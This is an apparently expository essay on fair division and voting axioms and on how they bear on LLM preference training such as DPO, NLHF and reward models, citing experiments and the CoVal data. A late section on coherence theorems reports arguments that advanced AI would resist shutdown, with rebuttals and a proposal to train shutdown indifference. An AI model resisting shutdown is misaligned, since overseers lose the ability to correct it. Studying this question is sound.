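Both solutions assigned the same rooms and collected the same total rent, so lowering one tenant's rent raised the others' by the same amount overall. The higher ratings therefore probably reflect a dislike of unequal benefits rather than larger benefits overall. In one apartment, the arbitrary solution gave the three tenants benefits of $21, $186 and $825, and the tenant with the $21 benefit wrote, "It looks like I am overpaying." The maximin solution gave each of them $344.

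The study is good evidence that envy-freeness alone doesn't satisfy people, although only 13% of those invited took part. It can't show how much people value envy-freeness, because both solutions were envy-free.

### Envy or inequality

An envy-free division is one in which nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. This differs from envy in the everyday sense, which is felt towards people who are better off. *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) separated the two by giving participants different values for the same objects. The 204 participants bargained by computer and received money according to the value of what they got.

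In some two-person rounds, one division gave the participants bundles worth about 46 and 47 to them, but the first person envied the second, whose bundle would have been worth 60 to the first. Another division was envy-free but gave them bundles worth about 55 and 38. Of the 70 pairs that reached agreement, 62 chose the nearly equal division and only four chose the envy-free one. When the nearly equal division was also envy-free, 66 of 70 pairs chose it. Equality therefore mattered much more than envy-freeness, which had a small effect.

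The experiment may understate how much people care about envy. The participants took home money instead of the objects, so they had little reason to mind who held which object. Goldman and Procaccia cite this problem as a reason to study people dividing real goods. The rent study did not have this problem, and its participants also preferred more equal benefits.

*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people see a difference between envy-freeness and EF1. 150 online participants were asked to imagine sharing treasure with three other pirates. In the EF1 divisions, the participant always envied someone. Participants who could ask to swap bundles were much more content with envy-free divisions than with EF1 ones. This result is close to what the definition of envy-freeness implies, so it reveals little about fairness.

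Other participants said whether their share was acceptable. They accepted envy-free divisions more often than EF1 ones when they saw only their own values for the treasure, but the difference was not significant when they also saw the others' values. Each version of the question had only 30 participants, who were paid $1 whatever they answered, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people regard the two standards as equally fair.

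### What the forms left out

In Lee and Baykal's *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (2017), 55 people used Spliddit in small groups to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game. The average ratings were about 5 on a seven-point fairness scale, but 30% of participants rated their own result 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's result that low. The paper describes results rated 4 or lower as "less than fair", although 4 is the middle of the scale.

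The interviews revealed several reasons for the low ratings. About two thirds of the participants thought it essential to split the items, tasks or money equally, even if an unequal split matched everyone's preferences better. Some would have given up part of their share to someone with a stronger need, but the site had no way to record this. When dividing goods, the site also gave everyone the same number of points, so someone who hardly cared about the result had as much influence as someone who cared a lot.

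The form for chores caused a different problem. People had to compare every chore with one that the site had picked at random, and say how many times they would do one to avoid doing the other once. Some people entered an extreme number to express a strong dislike, which distorted the division for the whole group. Others adjusted their answers to get what they wanted or to help someone else, so the algorithm wasn't working with their true preferences.

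In a second experiment, 103 people in 33 groups divided kitchen chores and then did them. Those who divided the chores by discussion rated the fairness of their own share at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who used Spliddit. Discussion let people volunteer, compromise and hear what the others wanted, so taking part may have raised the ratings as much as the division itself did. The participants were also dividing only an hour's work in a laboratory, where it was easy to speak openly. In the first study, about a quarter of the participants valued Spliddit as a way to avoid awkward conversations.

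People's ideas of fairness can also conflict with the Shapley axioms. In 2020 Greg d'Eon and Kate Larson reported an experiment in which people divided rewards among members of a team. Participants often gave something to a member who had added nothing, contrary to the null player axiom. They may have wanted to reward effort or team membership, which the Shapley value ignores.

Explaining a guarantee may not change how fair people think a division is. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lee and others in which explaining the procedure and the outcome did not make people see the result as fairer, but letting them change the allocation did.

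### When people can leave the procedure

People don't necessarily object to using a formula. Schneider and Krämer (2004), in *The Limitations of Fair Division*, described three procedures to 119 students. Of the 108 with a clear first choice, 64 chose a method called adjusted Knaster, and 30 chose the familiar rule in which one person divides and the other chooses.

Under adjusted Knaster, two people each distribute 100 points among the objects, and each object goes to whoever gave it more points. The person whose objects are worth more by their own points then compensates the other. The researchers counted a result as envy-free if both sides got at least half of the monetary total. They estimated that 75% of results would have been envy-free if the students had been forced to follow the rules. When students could revise their points after seeing the other side's, or keep the compensation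 they owed, the share fell to 18%. Of the 18 who could keep the compensation, 12 did.

The other side in this experiment was fictitious, and the 75% estimate comes from only 20 students. Still, the guarantee depended on the students being unable to break the rules, and they could have exploited the procedure even if they liked it for its fairness. But manipulation doesn't always make people think a result is unfair. Participants in the laboratory experiment in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) often manipulated envy-free procedures for dividing a cake, yet saw them as fairer than proportional ones.

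### Proportional spending in cities

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. Many of them fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which can leave a large minority with nothing. Suppose 100 residents vote on how to spend $100,000, and every project costs $20,000. If 60 residents support the same five parks and the other 40 support the same two libraries, the city spends the whole $100,000 on parks.

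The method of equal shares, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron developed, gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, here $1,000. It funds a project only if the project's supporters can pay for it from their shares, starting with the projects that cost each supporter the least. The 60 park supporters can pay for three parks, and the 40 library supporters can pay for both libraries. The method guarantees that a group with common preferences can direct spending roughly in proportion to its size.

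Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used the method in 2023. In Aarau it funded 17 projects, while the usual rule would have funded 7 with the same votes. Funding more, mostly smaller projects doesn't show that residents considered the result fairer. Joshua Yang and colleagues tested that more directly by asking people to vote on a fictional city budget, and participants judged equal shares to be fairer than the usual rule.

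The same participants preferred to rank projects or distribute points among them rather than just mark the ones they approved of. Like the complaints about Spliddit, this suggests that designers should examine the input form as carefully as the algorithm. A guarantee applies only to the answers people can enter. An annotator who can only choose the better of two responses can't report that both are unacceptable, or that someone else has more at stake in the answer. Before choosing an algorithm for its guarantee, a designer can show a few people sample results, ask what seems unfair about them, and check whether the form could have recorded those concerns. If it couldn't, a stronger guarantee won't address them unless the form changes too.

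## Test the guarantee in the trained model

Spliddit's program computed the division that its theorem described, so users who disliked a division were objecting to the rule or to the form. The theorems about DPO and NLHF describe each method's optimal distribution, but training a language model may produce a different one. The trained model may therefore lack a guaranteed property or avoid a proved violation. Holliday and colleagues calculated what each method should do with real preference data, then trained models and compared the results.

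### Three axioms for a training method

Besides monotonicity, under which moving up in someone's ranking never hurts a response, the researchers tested two other axioms:

- **Involvement:** this combines positive involvement with its mirror image, so adding a person who ranks a response first doesn't lower its probability, and adding one who ranks it last doesn't raise it.
- **Commutativity:** training on one group's preferences and then on another's gives the same result as the reverse order.

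Commutativity comes from Bayesian epistemology, the study of how evidence should change beliefs. It means that the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't affect the conclusion.

DPO satisfies commutativity and monotonicity but violates involvement at every value of its drift parameter β. NLHF violates involvement and commutativity at every value of τ. It is monotone only if τ is at least 3/8, or at least 1/8 for complete rankings.

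### Why NLHF's threshold is hard to meet

Under NLHF, a response gains probability by beating the responses that the model often writes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If someone changes their ranking to put A above B, B becomes less common. C then faces B less often, so C becomes more common. Because C beats A, A's probability falls if this indirect loss exceeds its direct gain against B.

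The indirect effect depends on the sum of the margins around the loop,

m(A, B) + m(B, C) + m(C, A),

where m(x, y) is again the margin of x over y, now counting only people who compared the two. If the sum can never be larger than K or smaller than −K, the proof guarantees monotonicity for τ of at least K/8. When each annotator compares only one pair, all three margins can be unanimous, so K is 3. A person who ranks all three responses can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so K is 1. Standard preference data mostly consist of single comparisons, which makes 3/8 the relevant bound.

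A penalty that strong lets people's preferences change the model only a little. If there are only two responses and everyone prefers A to B, NLHF multiplies the odds of A against B by 3.8 at τ = 3/8 and by 55 at τ = 1/8. At the original experiments' τ of 0.008, it multiplies them by about 10²⁷. At the 3/8 and 1/8 thresholds, a response that the starting model almost never writes stays rare even if everyone prefers it.

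A penalty this strong may also be unnecessary. On the CoVal data, Holliday and colleagues found that monotonicity violations of at least one percentage point had already disappeared at τ = 0.05.

### How a first-place vote can hurt a response

An example from the proof about DPO shows how involvement fails. Three people have the rankings A > C > B, C > A > B, and C > B > A. A fourth person then joins with the ranking A > B > C. The table gives the Bradley–Terry strengths that fit their comparisons, with B's strength set to 1.

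| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3.14 | 1 | 9.88 |
| Four people | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The newcomer prefers A to B but also prefers B to C, which had been by far the strongest response and had never lost to B. The win over C raises B's strength slightly more than the newcomer's preference for A raises A's, so A's strength relative to B falls from 3.14 to 3.

At the common setting of β = 0.1, DPO raises the strengths to the tenth power, so A's advantage over B falls from a factor of about 94,000 to about 59,000. If the starting model writes B 75,000 times as often as A and writes C too rarely to matter, A's final probability falls from 56% to 44%.

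Real rankings can produce much larger falls. On one CoVal prompt, starting from the language model Mistral Nemo, adding a person who ranks a response first lowers that response's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. Its odds shrink by a factor of 19, but a 25% drop in its relative strength is enough to cause this, because that strength is raised to the tenth power. On another prompt, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a person who ranks a response last raises its probability from 0.07 to more than 0.99.

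Both examples depend on a lopsided starting model. In the first, the response the newcomer supports starts with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. Holliday and colleagues found only negligible involvement violations for DPO when all four responses start out equally likely. NLHF can produce a violation even with equal starting probabilities. In one example, a person ranks a response higher and its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.53.

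### How many real profiles contain a violation

The rankings come from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), for which OpenAI had about 1,000 people from 19 countries each rank the responses to up to 20 prompts. The prompts concern contested values, and a language model wrote the responses to represent different points of view, so people probably disagreed more often than they would about ordinary requests.

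The 5% rate of monotonicity violations given earlier covers only the profiles that one person can sway by at least one percentage point. Holliday and colleagues calculated the rate for involvement in the same way, by removing one person at a time. Their appendix also gives the rates over all profiles. The ranges in the table cover three starting models: Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo.

| Method and axiom | Profiles one person can sway | Violations among these | Violations among all profiles |
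|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF (τ = 0.01), monotonicity | 171–211 | 3.5–6.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| NLHF (τ = 0.01), involvement | 110–148 | 4.1–10.1% | 0.4–1.1% |
| DPO (β = 0.1), involvement | 105–158 | 13.9–19.6% | 1.2–1.7% |

The researchers consider the middle column of percentages more relevant, because it is "hardly reassuring" if violations are rare only because one person seldom matters. A developer who wants to know how many prompts are affected needs the last column, where the highest rate is about one profile in 60.

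That rate is low partly because these methods change the model's choice among the four responses so little. A method that made no use of people's preferences would never violate monotonicity or involvement. At the settings in the table, the ideal result of DPO moves at least 1% of the probability on only 154 to 199 of the 1,320 profiles to which the theory applies, and that of NLHF does so on 215 to 279 of 1,399. On the other profiles, the gaps between the starting probabilities outweigh people's preferences.

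A profile also counts if any one of its roughly 17 people could cause a violation, so a particular person's vote is much less likely to backfire than the table suggests.

### When the order of training matters

The commutativity results are more worrying for NLHF. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write A, B or C. Three people's rankings form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a fourth person ranks A, B, C. If the model is trained on the cycle first, its probabilities don't change, and training on the fourth person's ranking then favours A. If the order is reversed, A is already the most common response when training on the cycle begins, so that training favours C, which beats A. The model therefore ends up with different probabilities depending on the order.

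In CoVal, the effect can reverse the outcome. Holliday and colleagues divided the annotators for one prompt into two groups and calculated the results with τ at 0.01. NLHF gives practically all the probability to one response in one order and to another response in the other order.

Between 18% and 21% of all profiles had an order effect of at least one percentage point at this setting. Among those profiles, the median effect was at least 35 points for each starting model. The median for violations of the other two axioms was mostly 5 to 10 points. The true share of profiles with an order effect may be higher, because the researchers skipped profiles with more than 12 distinct rankings and always kept people with identical rankings together.

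But these figures describe the worst split the researchers could find. A profile with 12 distinct rankings can be divided in 2,047 ways, and the profile counts if any of them produces an order effect. Random batches of annotators might seldom produce one. The result is most relevant to developers who train on different populations in separate stages, and it doesn't affect anyone who trains on all the preferences at once.

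DPO avoids order effects because each stage multiplies the starting probabilities by factors that depend only on that stage's comparisons, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. Dividing the data into stages can still matter. If a developer runs DPO twice on the same comparisons, starting the second run from the first result, the factors apply twice and the model moves further than it would in one run.

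### What the trained models did

All these figures come from formulas for the ideal result. To test them, Holliday and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each profile where the formula predicted a noticeable change. This took 520 DPO runs across the three models.

The formula predicted 67 involvement violations of at least one percentage point, and the models trained with DPO reproduced 65 of them, so the violations are not just artefacts of the mathematics. But the researchers used pilot runs to choose the learning rate and other settings that gave the best agreement with the formula. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can reach its theoretical optimum, but not that it usually does.

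Ordinary training also covers many prompts at once. When the researchers trained a single adapter on all 154 of the Qwen2.5 profiles, the results were further from the formula's predictions, especially where the predicted change was large. On some profiles, the trained model's most likely response wasn't the one the formula ranked first. The researchers didn't report how many violations remained, so the figure of 65 out of 67 may not apply to a model trained in the usual way.

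The NLHF experiments used an algorithm called Nash-MD in 715 runs. The trained models agreed well with the formula overall, but there were extreme outliers. In some cases, people strongly supported a response that the starting model almost never wrote. The formula gave that response a probability near 1, while the trained model moved towards another response that had been more likely at the start. Nash-MD learns from the responses it samples, so it may rarely have sampled the one people wanted. Making it explore more often worsened the agreement, and training for longer didn't reliably remove the largest errors.

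As a result, Nash-MD reproduced the predicted violations less reliably than DPO did, though large order effects still appeared in at least a third of the predicted cases. This is only partly good news for the method, because if training doesn't reach the NLHF optimum, the optimum's attractive properties are also in doubt, including the selection of Condorcet winners and the limit on lost welfare. In the outliers, a popular response should have won but didn't.

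The experiments measured only the relative probabilities of the four ranked responses, which are a small fraction of what a language model can write. Training on one person's preference for a cautious answer over a blunt one may also make the model more cautious on other prompts. This generalization could spread a violation or remove it, and we can't tell which from an axiom about four fixed responses.

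A developer could repeat the test on a few hundred of their own prompts by changing or removing one person's ranking, retraining and comparing the results. The whole set of experiments took an estimated 200 hours of GPU time.

### Do methods with better axioms produce better models?

Developers also want to know whether a method chosen for its axioms beats standard training. The evidence is strongest for NLHF and its relatives, but most of it concerns overall quality. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in the original NLHF experiments, the NLHF model won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF model at summarising text. This fits the guarantee that NLHF without a drift penalty wins at least half its comparisons against any other model, but the experiment covers only one rival. A stricter test would be to train new models to beat the NLHF model.

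*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested a related method, Direct Nash Optimization, on the small model Mistral 7B. After three rounds of training, the model won 18.4% of comparisons with GPT-4o, adjusted for the length of the answers. It won 7.1% after DPO on a fixed dataset and about 6.8% before either training. The gap is large, but the two methods differ in more than their objective. Direct Nash Optimization trained the model over several rounds and could use GPT-4o's responses, which may have made the model's answers resemble GPT-4o's. Each result comes from a single run. The score against an older version of GPT-4 fell slightly in the third round.

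Pásztor and colleagues compared their two-step method with RLHF and NLHF, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The policy that answers first did about as well as the NLHF model. The policy that revises the answer beat both baselines, but it had the advantage of seeing a first attempt. The result is better evidence for revision than for any particular aggregation rule.

In the Paris experiment by Procaccia and colleagues, the clone-robust method passed a direct test of the property it guarantees. But the test was run on reward models, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained on those rewards would write better answers.

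For Copeland-style training there is less evidence. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose the loss

−y s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ²,

where Δ is the difference between two responses' rewards, y is 1 or −1 depending on which one the annotator preferred, and s is a smooth step from −1 to 1. They prove that for any single pair, the best Δ favours the majority's choice. Bradley–Terry training has that property too, yet it produces Borda rankings when it fits many pairs together.

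The formula for their loss implies that if the step is sharp, λ is tiny and all pairs are equally common, the total loss across many pairs is lowest for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. This is Kemeny's rule rather than Copeland's. Kemeny's rule also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, so the main axiom still holds in that limit. But An and colleagues tested the loss only in synthetic experiments, which can't show whether it improves a real language model.

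A method can even get a lower win rate because it satisfies its guarantee. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that without a drift penalty, both RLHF and NLHF always choose the more popular of two responses, however narrow its lead, and proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and a proportional model writes A 60% of the time. A model that always writes A would beat it in 54% of comparisons, if people split evenly between identical answers. A developer who wants proportionality therefore has to measure it directly instead of relying on win rates.

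### Reward over-optimization

Training can also fail by optimizing the reward model too hard. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with good aggregation properties may not produce a policy with those properties, because strong optimization can magnify small errors in the rewards.

Suppose a starting model gives a sound answer 99.9% of the time and a useless but impressive-looking one 0.1% of the time. The reward model ranks all the sound answers correctly but scores the useless one a point higher than them. RLHF multiplies the odds of the useless answer by exp(1/β), which raises its probability to 0.27% if β is 1 and to about 96% if β is 0.1. If annotators had compared only responses sampled from the starting model, the useless answer would have appeared in about one comparison in 500, so the reward model would have looked almost perfect.

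Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2023. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of n responses, the large model's score followed the curve

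d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and further optimization makes the answers worse.

Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a weak guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that specialised reward models did much better than its checklist method on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response, but were generally worse at supervising training. One of them, Skywork, improved the trained model on three benchmarks but made it worse on two instruction-following tests.

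If the proof of an axiom such as Pareto optimality covers only the responses that people compared, it guarantees nothing about the other high-scoring responses that training finds. A stronger drift penalty limits this search, but it also keeps the model from adopting answers that people prefer when the starting model rarely writes them. Developers can look for the point where answers start to get worse by asking people to compare responses from several stages of training. They can't rely on the reward model's scores for this, because the scores may keep rising past that point.

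## Decide how much weight the result deserves

A developer can retrain a model, confirm that a proved violation occurs, and still not know whether the violation is a reason to change methods. Often the developer has to choose a method before they can run such a test. Researchers disagree about how much a theorem should count in these decisions, partly because they want axioms for different purposes.

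### How a theorem can improve a prediction

In economics, an axiomatization is usually a proof that two descriptions of behaviour are equivalent. For example, a person's choices from a finite set maximise some utility function if and only if the person can compare any two options (completeness) and never prefers in a circle (transitivity). Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) ask in *What are axiomatizations good for?* how such a result can help predict behaviour. If 78% of the people in a dataset choose as utility maximisers would, the same 78% satisfy the axioms, so the theorem can't make the model fit any better.

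They answer that axioms help people judge a model when data can't. This happens when nobody has developed the theory far enough to test it, when every available theory fails somewhere, or when the relevant test is impractical. For instance, around 1950 Leonard Savage used axioms to persuade leading economists to adopt expected utility, the average of an option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Nobody could yet know how well models built on it would work.

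Prospect theory gives a more specific example. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 for gambles with at most two outcomes besides the status quo. An obvious way to extend it to more outcomes is to turn each probability into a weight, multiply it by the outcome's value, and add these up. Suppose a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.15 and a 20% chance gets 0.25. A 20% chance of $100 then scores 25, while a 10% chance of $100 plus a 10% chance of $99 scores 29.85, although the second gamble is plainly worse. The formula violates an axiom called first-order stochastic dominance. In 1992 Kahneman and Tversky published a version that satisfies it. Complicated gambles confuse people, so experiments with them would have been hard to interpret. The axiom guided the theory where the data were weak.

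Gilboa and colleagues limit these answers to models of individual choice. They treat axioms for voting and fair division as statements of aims, such as fairness, rather than as descriptions of data.

*How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (Dekel and Lipman, 2009) suggests that a model can still be useful after a wrong prediction if the mistake comes from a simplification that its explanation doesn't need. Suppose an economist explains house insurance by assuming that people dislike risk and care only about money. The model wrongly implies that they never play poker with friends. The economist can still use it to predict car insurance purchases, because the explanation doesn't need people to care only about money.

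By the same reasoning, a violation counts more against a training method if it comes from the feature that makes the method attractive. NLHF's monotonicity failures, for example, come from the same head-to-head contests that help it find Condorcet winners. DPO's largest involvement violations, by contrast, depend on a lopsided starting model and a weak drift penalty, and a developer can change both.

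### How many cases it takes to find a violation

The economist William Thomson distinguishes punctual axioms, which restrict the result in one case at a time, from relational axioms, which restrict how results in different cases relate to each other. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) make this distinction more precise by defining an axiom's dimensionality as the smallest number of cases that is always enough to expose a rule that violates it. The number is one for Pareto optimality, two for anonymity (treating all voters alike) and three for population-consistency. Proving that a rule is a dictatorship can require checking every possible case, since the rule might ignore the supposed dictator in just one.

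For a training method, a case is a training run. A developer who knows what everyone prefers can detect a Pareto violation from one run. Detecting a monotonicity violation requires a second run with one person's ranking changed. Detecting a commutativity violation requires four runs, because each of the two orders has two stages. Users see only one trained model, so a lack of complaints is no evidence that a method satisfies a relational axiom such as monotonicity or commutativity.

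Testing also can't confirm that an axiom always holds. If 17 annotators each rank four responses, there are 24¹⁷ possible profiles, or about 3 × 10²³, so only a proof can cover them all.

### Axioms as explanations

Ariel Procaccia, who helped create Spliddit, argued in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* (2019) that axioms should help people understand the results they receive, as well as help experts choose a rule. *Axiomatic Engineering* (Endriss, 2025) describes software that automatically finds explanations based on axioms.

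For example, suppose Ana ranks tea, coffee, juice; Ben ranks coffee, tea, juice; and Carla ranks juice, tea, coffee. Each drink has one first-place vote, but three axioms together justify choosing tea:

- **Faithfulness:** if Ana were the only voter, tea would win.
- **Cancellation:** Ben's and Carla's rankings are exact opposites, so on their own they would produce a three-way tie.
- **Reinforcement:** if two groups' sets of winners overlap, the combined group elects the overlap, which here is tea.

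The explanation can persuade only people who accept all three axioms, and it describes the real decision only if the rule in use satisfies them. A chatbot's answer would be harder to explain this way, because training on other prompts also affects what the model writes.

### What experiments added to auction theory

In *Progress in Economics*, Alexandrova and Northcott study a famous success of economic theory, the auctions of radio spectrum that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began in 1994. Seven auctions raised $20 billion in two years, far more than anyone had expected. New Zealand had earlier auctioned spectrum with no minimum price and charged each winner the second-highest bid. A student there won a television licence with a bid of $5 and paid nothing, because nobody else had bid.

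Game theory left major questions about the auction open, though newspapers and some of the economists involved gave it credit. The theory predicted that open bidding would raise revenue by reassuring bidders that they weren't overpaying and lower it by making collusion easier, but not which effect would be larger. No model covered the whole auction.

Charles Plott's team at the California Institute of Technology ran experiments to help fill the gaps. They found that some bidders stayed in just to raise a rival's price, especially when they could tell the rival was still bidding. The effect of one rule often depended on the other rules and on details of the software, so the team tested complete designs. Students bid with the FCC's own software and then tried to break it, while a separate program checked its calculations.

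Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that a theoretical model supplies an "open formula", a statement that a certain feature causes a certain behaviour under conditions the model doesn't fully specify. Researchers have to find those conditions by experiment. They think the auction's success is evidence for the final design but not for the theory. Others give the theory more credit. Van Basshuysen (2020) notes that Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson won the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for work on auction theory that included its application to the FCC auctions. Alexandrova and Northcott themselves accept that the design would have been impossible without the theory.

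An auction format needs testing again when the conditions around it change. Six years after the first FCC auction, Switzerland sold four licences in an auction with rising prices. The government let companies agree to bid jointly, the number of bidders fell from nine to four, and the licences sold for a fifteenth of what it had hoped. Developers who choose a training method for its guarantee risk a similar failure if they change the data, the drift penalty or the starting model without testing the whole pipeline again.

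### Whether social choice should guide alignment

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers already make collective decisions when they train on many people's judgments, and that social choice theory can help them make those decisions deliberately. Its agenda includes whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect, how to combine it and how to use the result.

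Others see more urgent problems than aggregation. The audit by Ghafouri and colleagues suggests checking first whether labels reflect preferences at all. Dai and Fleisig emphasise that a reward model must work for people, prompts and responses outside its training data. The theorems by Holliday and colleagues don't cover such generalization, so they can't show how much aggregation matters compared with it.

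These positions differ mainly on where to spend effort, and less on theory. A developer can compare the options by changing only the rule in one training run and improving only the data in another. Changing the rule is most likely to help where annotators are deeply divided.

### Two reactions to a violation

Holliday and Pacuit describe two reactions to violations, which require different evidence. One is that only frequent violations matter (the frequency view), and the other is that even a rare violation casts doubt on the whole rule (the principle view).

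Anyone who takes the frequency view has to decide which cases to count. Holliday and Pacuit argue that, for a choice between a rule that violates an axiom and one that satisfies it, the relevant cases are those where the two rules pick different winners. Suppose the two rules disagree on 50 of 1,000 profiles, and violations occur in 10 profiles, all among those 50. The violation rate is 1% overall but 20% where the choice of rule makes a difference.

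They also compare violations with "voter potency", the chance that one voter's ballot makes some candidate lose. In their simulations, violations of positive involvement could be rare overall, yet under certain rules much of a voter's influence worked against the voter's own favourite. Violations also became more common with more candidates. They cite a similar finding by Felix Brandt and colleagues for a related axiom, that voting should never give someone a worse result than staying home. With four candidates, the failure rate was below 4% for every rule tested except Copeland, but it rose considerably with more. A violation rate measured on four responses per prompt may therefore underestimate the rate for a larger set.

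Low violation rates don't refute the principle view, but its supporters have to explain what is wrong with the principle. Holliday and colleagues take a milder position. They write that the possibility of violations "may increase our humility" about how well DPO and NLHF align models in general, but they don't consider either method fundamentally misconceived.

The principle view deserves the most weight where quality is hard to measure. If a developer can compare two models directly on representative prompts, the results already reflect any damage from a bad principle, except on tasks that nobody has tested or that people can't judge. Gilboa and colleagues likewise find axioms most useful for prediction where the question can't be settled with data.

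### The dispute over coherence theorems

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between gambles. A person chooses as if maximising expected utility exactly when their preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further axioms:

- **Continuity:** if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if someone prefers P to Q, they also prefer a gamble between P and R to one between Q and R with the same odds.

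Some AI researchers have used results of this kind, often called coherence theorems, to predict the behaviour of advanced AI. They argue that an agent violating the axioms will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and that a highly capable AI would avoid such losses and so would maximise expected utility. Some also infer that it would pursue a goal relentlessly and resist shutdown.

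In the essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah challenged the last step. If utility can depend on everything an agent does, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it always twitches and 0 to all others. Predicting that an AI will seek resources requires a further assumption about what it values, such as that it values the number of paperclips in the world.

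Economists have met the same problem. Gilboa and colleagues discuss Amartya Sen's example of a person who likes apples but always takes the second largest to avoid looking greedy. These choices don't fit any utility function over apples alone. Counting politeness as part of the outcome makes them fit one, but this doesn't help researchers who only have data on the apples.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step, arguing that the theorems don't prove that every agent must maximise expected utility to avoid bad trades. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes that preferences are complete. Suppose an AI prefers a good seat on a flight to a bad one, but has no preference between either seat and a train ticket. Its preferences are incomplete, so it might swap the good seat for the train ticket, then the train ticket for the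 bad seat, and end up worse off than it started. But it can avoid this without completing its preferences if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already given up. It would then keep the train ticket.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that such an agent would have a reason to complete its preferences. Suppose an agent accepts a change only if neither speed nor quality gets worse. Half the time it can gain 10 points of speed for 1 point of quality, and half the time the reverse. It refuses both offers. If it committed in advance to accepting both, it would gain an average of 4.5 points on each measure, but it would then trade speed against quality as an agent with complete preferences does. Also in 2023, Sami Petersen published a formal decision rule that lets an agent keep incomplete preferences and still avoid the bad trades.

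One can accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof and still dispute the prediction, because the prediction depends on three premises outside the proof: that training produces complete preferences, that it removes the other inconsistencies, and that the resulting utility function concerns the state of the world rather than the agent's own conduct. Evidence about how AI systems behave after training bears on all three premises, and developers may be able to influence whether they hold. For example, Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown.

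### Questions for each kind of result

The table lists what to ask before giving a theorem weight in a decision.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| An axiom that the method satisfies | How often would the alternative method break it? Does the proof cover the responses that users will see? Which assumptions can nobody check? |
| A violation | What causes it? How often does it occur where the available methods differ? How much harm does it do? Can someone trigger it? |
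| A characterization | Does this use call for every axiom on the list? Which axiom excludes the closest rival? What useful property does the rule lack? |
| An impossibility theorem | Do real inputs contain the conflict? Which axiom would be least costly to weaken? |

A guarantee adds little if the alternative almost never breaks the axiom, as with several failures that were rare in the election audits. It is also hard to rely on if its assumptions can't be tested, as is true of some assumptions in causal inference.

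A characterization's context matters more than the elegance of its proof. *Camels, Dummy, and the Importance of Context* uses the dummy axiom, under which someone who contributes nothing receives nothing, to show how an axiom can be meaningless in practice. It warns that characterizations built on axioms unrelated to their setting can undermine the whole axiomatic approach. Dekel and Lipman point out that a single known axiom is enough to design a test that could refute a model, but only a complete list of axioms ensures that no important implication is missing.

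A developer can learn how much each axiom matters by dropping one at a time and seeing which serious alternatives it had ruled out. Without composition-consistency, for example, the remaining axioms in the case for maximal lotteries also allow picking a person at random and using their favourite. Endriss and Schmidtlein propose measuring an axiom's strength by the share of all conceivable rules that violate it, and using Shapley's formula to divide credit for a theorem among its axioms. A developer can learn less from this because nobody would consider using most conceivable rules.

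An impossibility theorem is most useful for planning. A developer who knows that no method has every property on the list can stop looking for one and decide which property to give up. If the properties conflict only on unusual profiles, the developer may be able to keep them all on ordinary profiles and decide separately how to handle the unusual ones.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has to choose between two training methods. Method A sometimes favours one response when everyone prefers another. Method B is guaranteed not to do this, but its answers are slightly worse on average. The numbers below are invented. One point is the difference between an ordinary answer and a clearly better one, and B's quality loss is measured separately from A's violations.

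| Estimate | Best guess | Plausible range | Method A becomes better if the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate under A | 1% of prompts | 0.3% to 2% | below 0.69% |
| Harm per violation | 8 points | 6 to 10 | below 5.6 |
| Share of violations that B prevents | 90% | 80% to 100% | below 62.5% |
| Loss of general quality under B | 0.05 points per prompt | 0.03 to 0.07 | above 0.072 |

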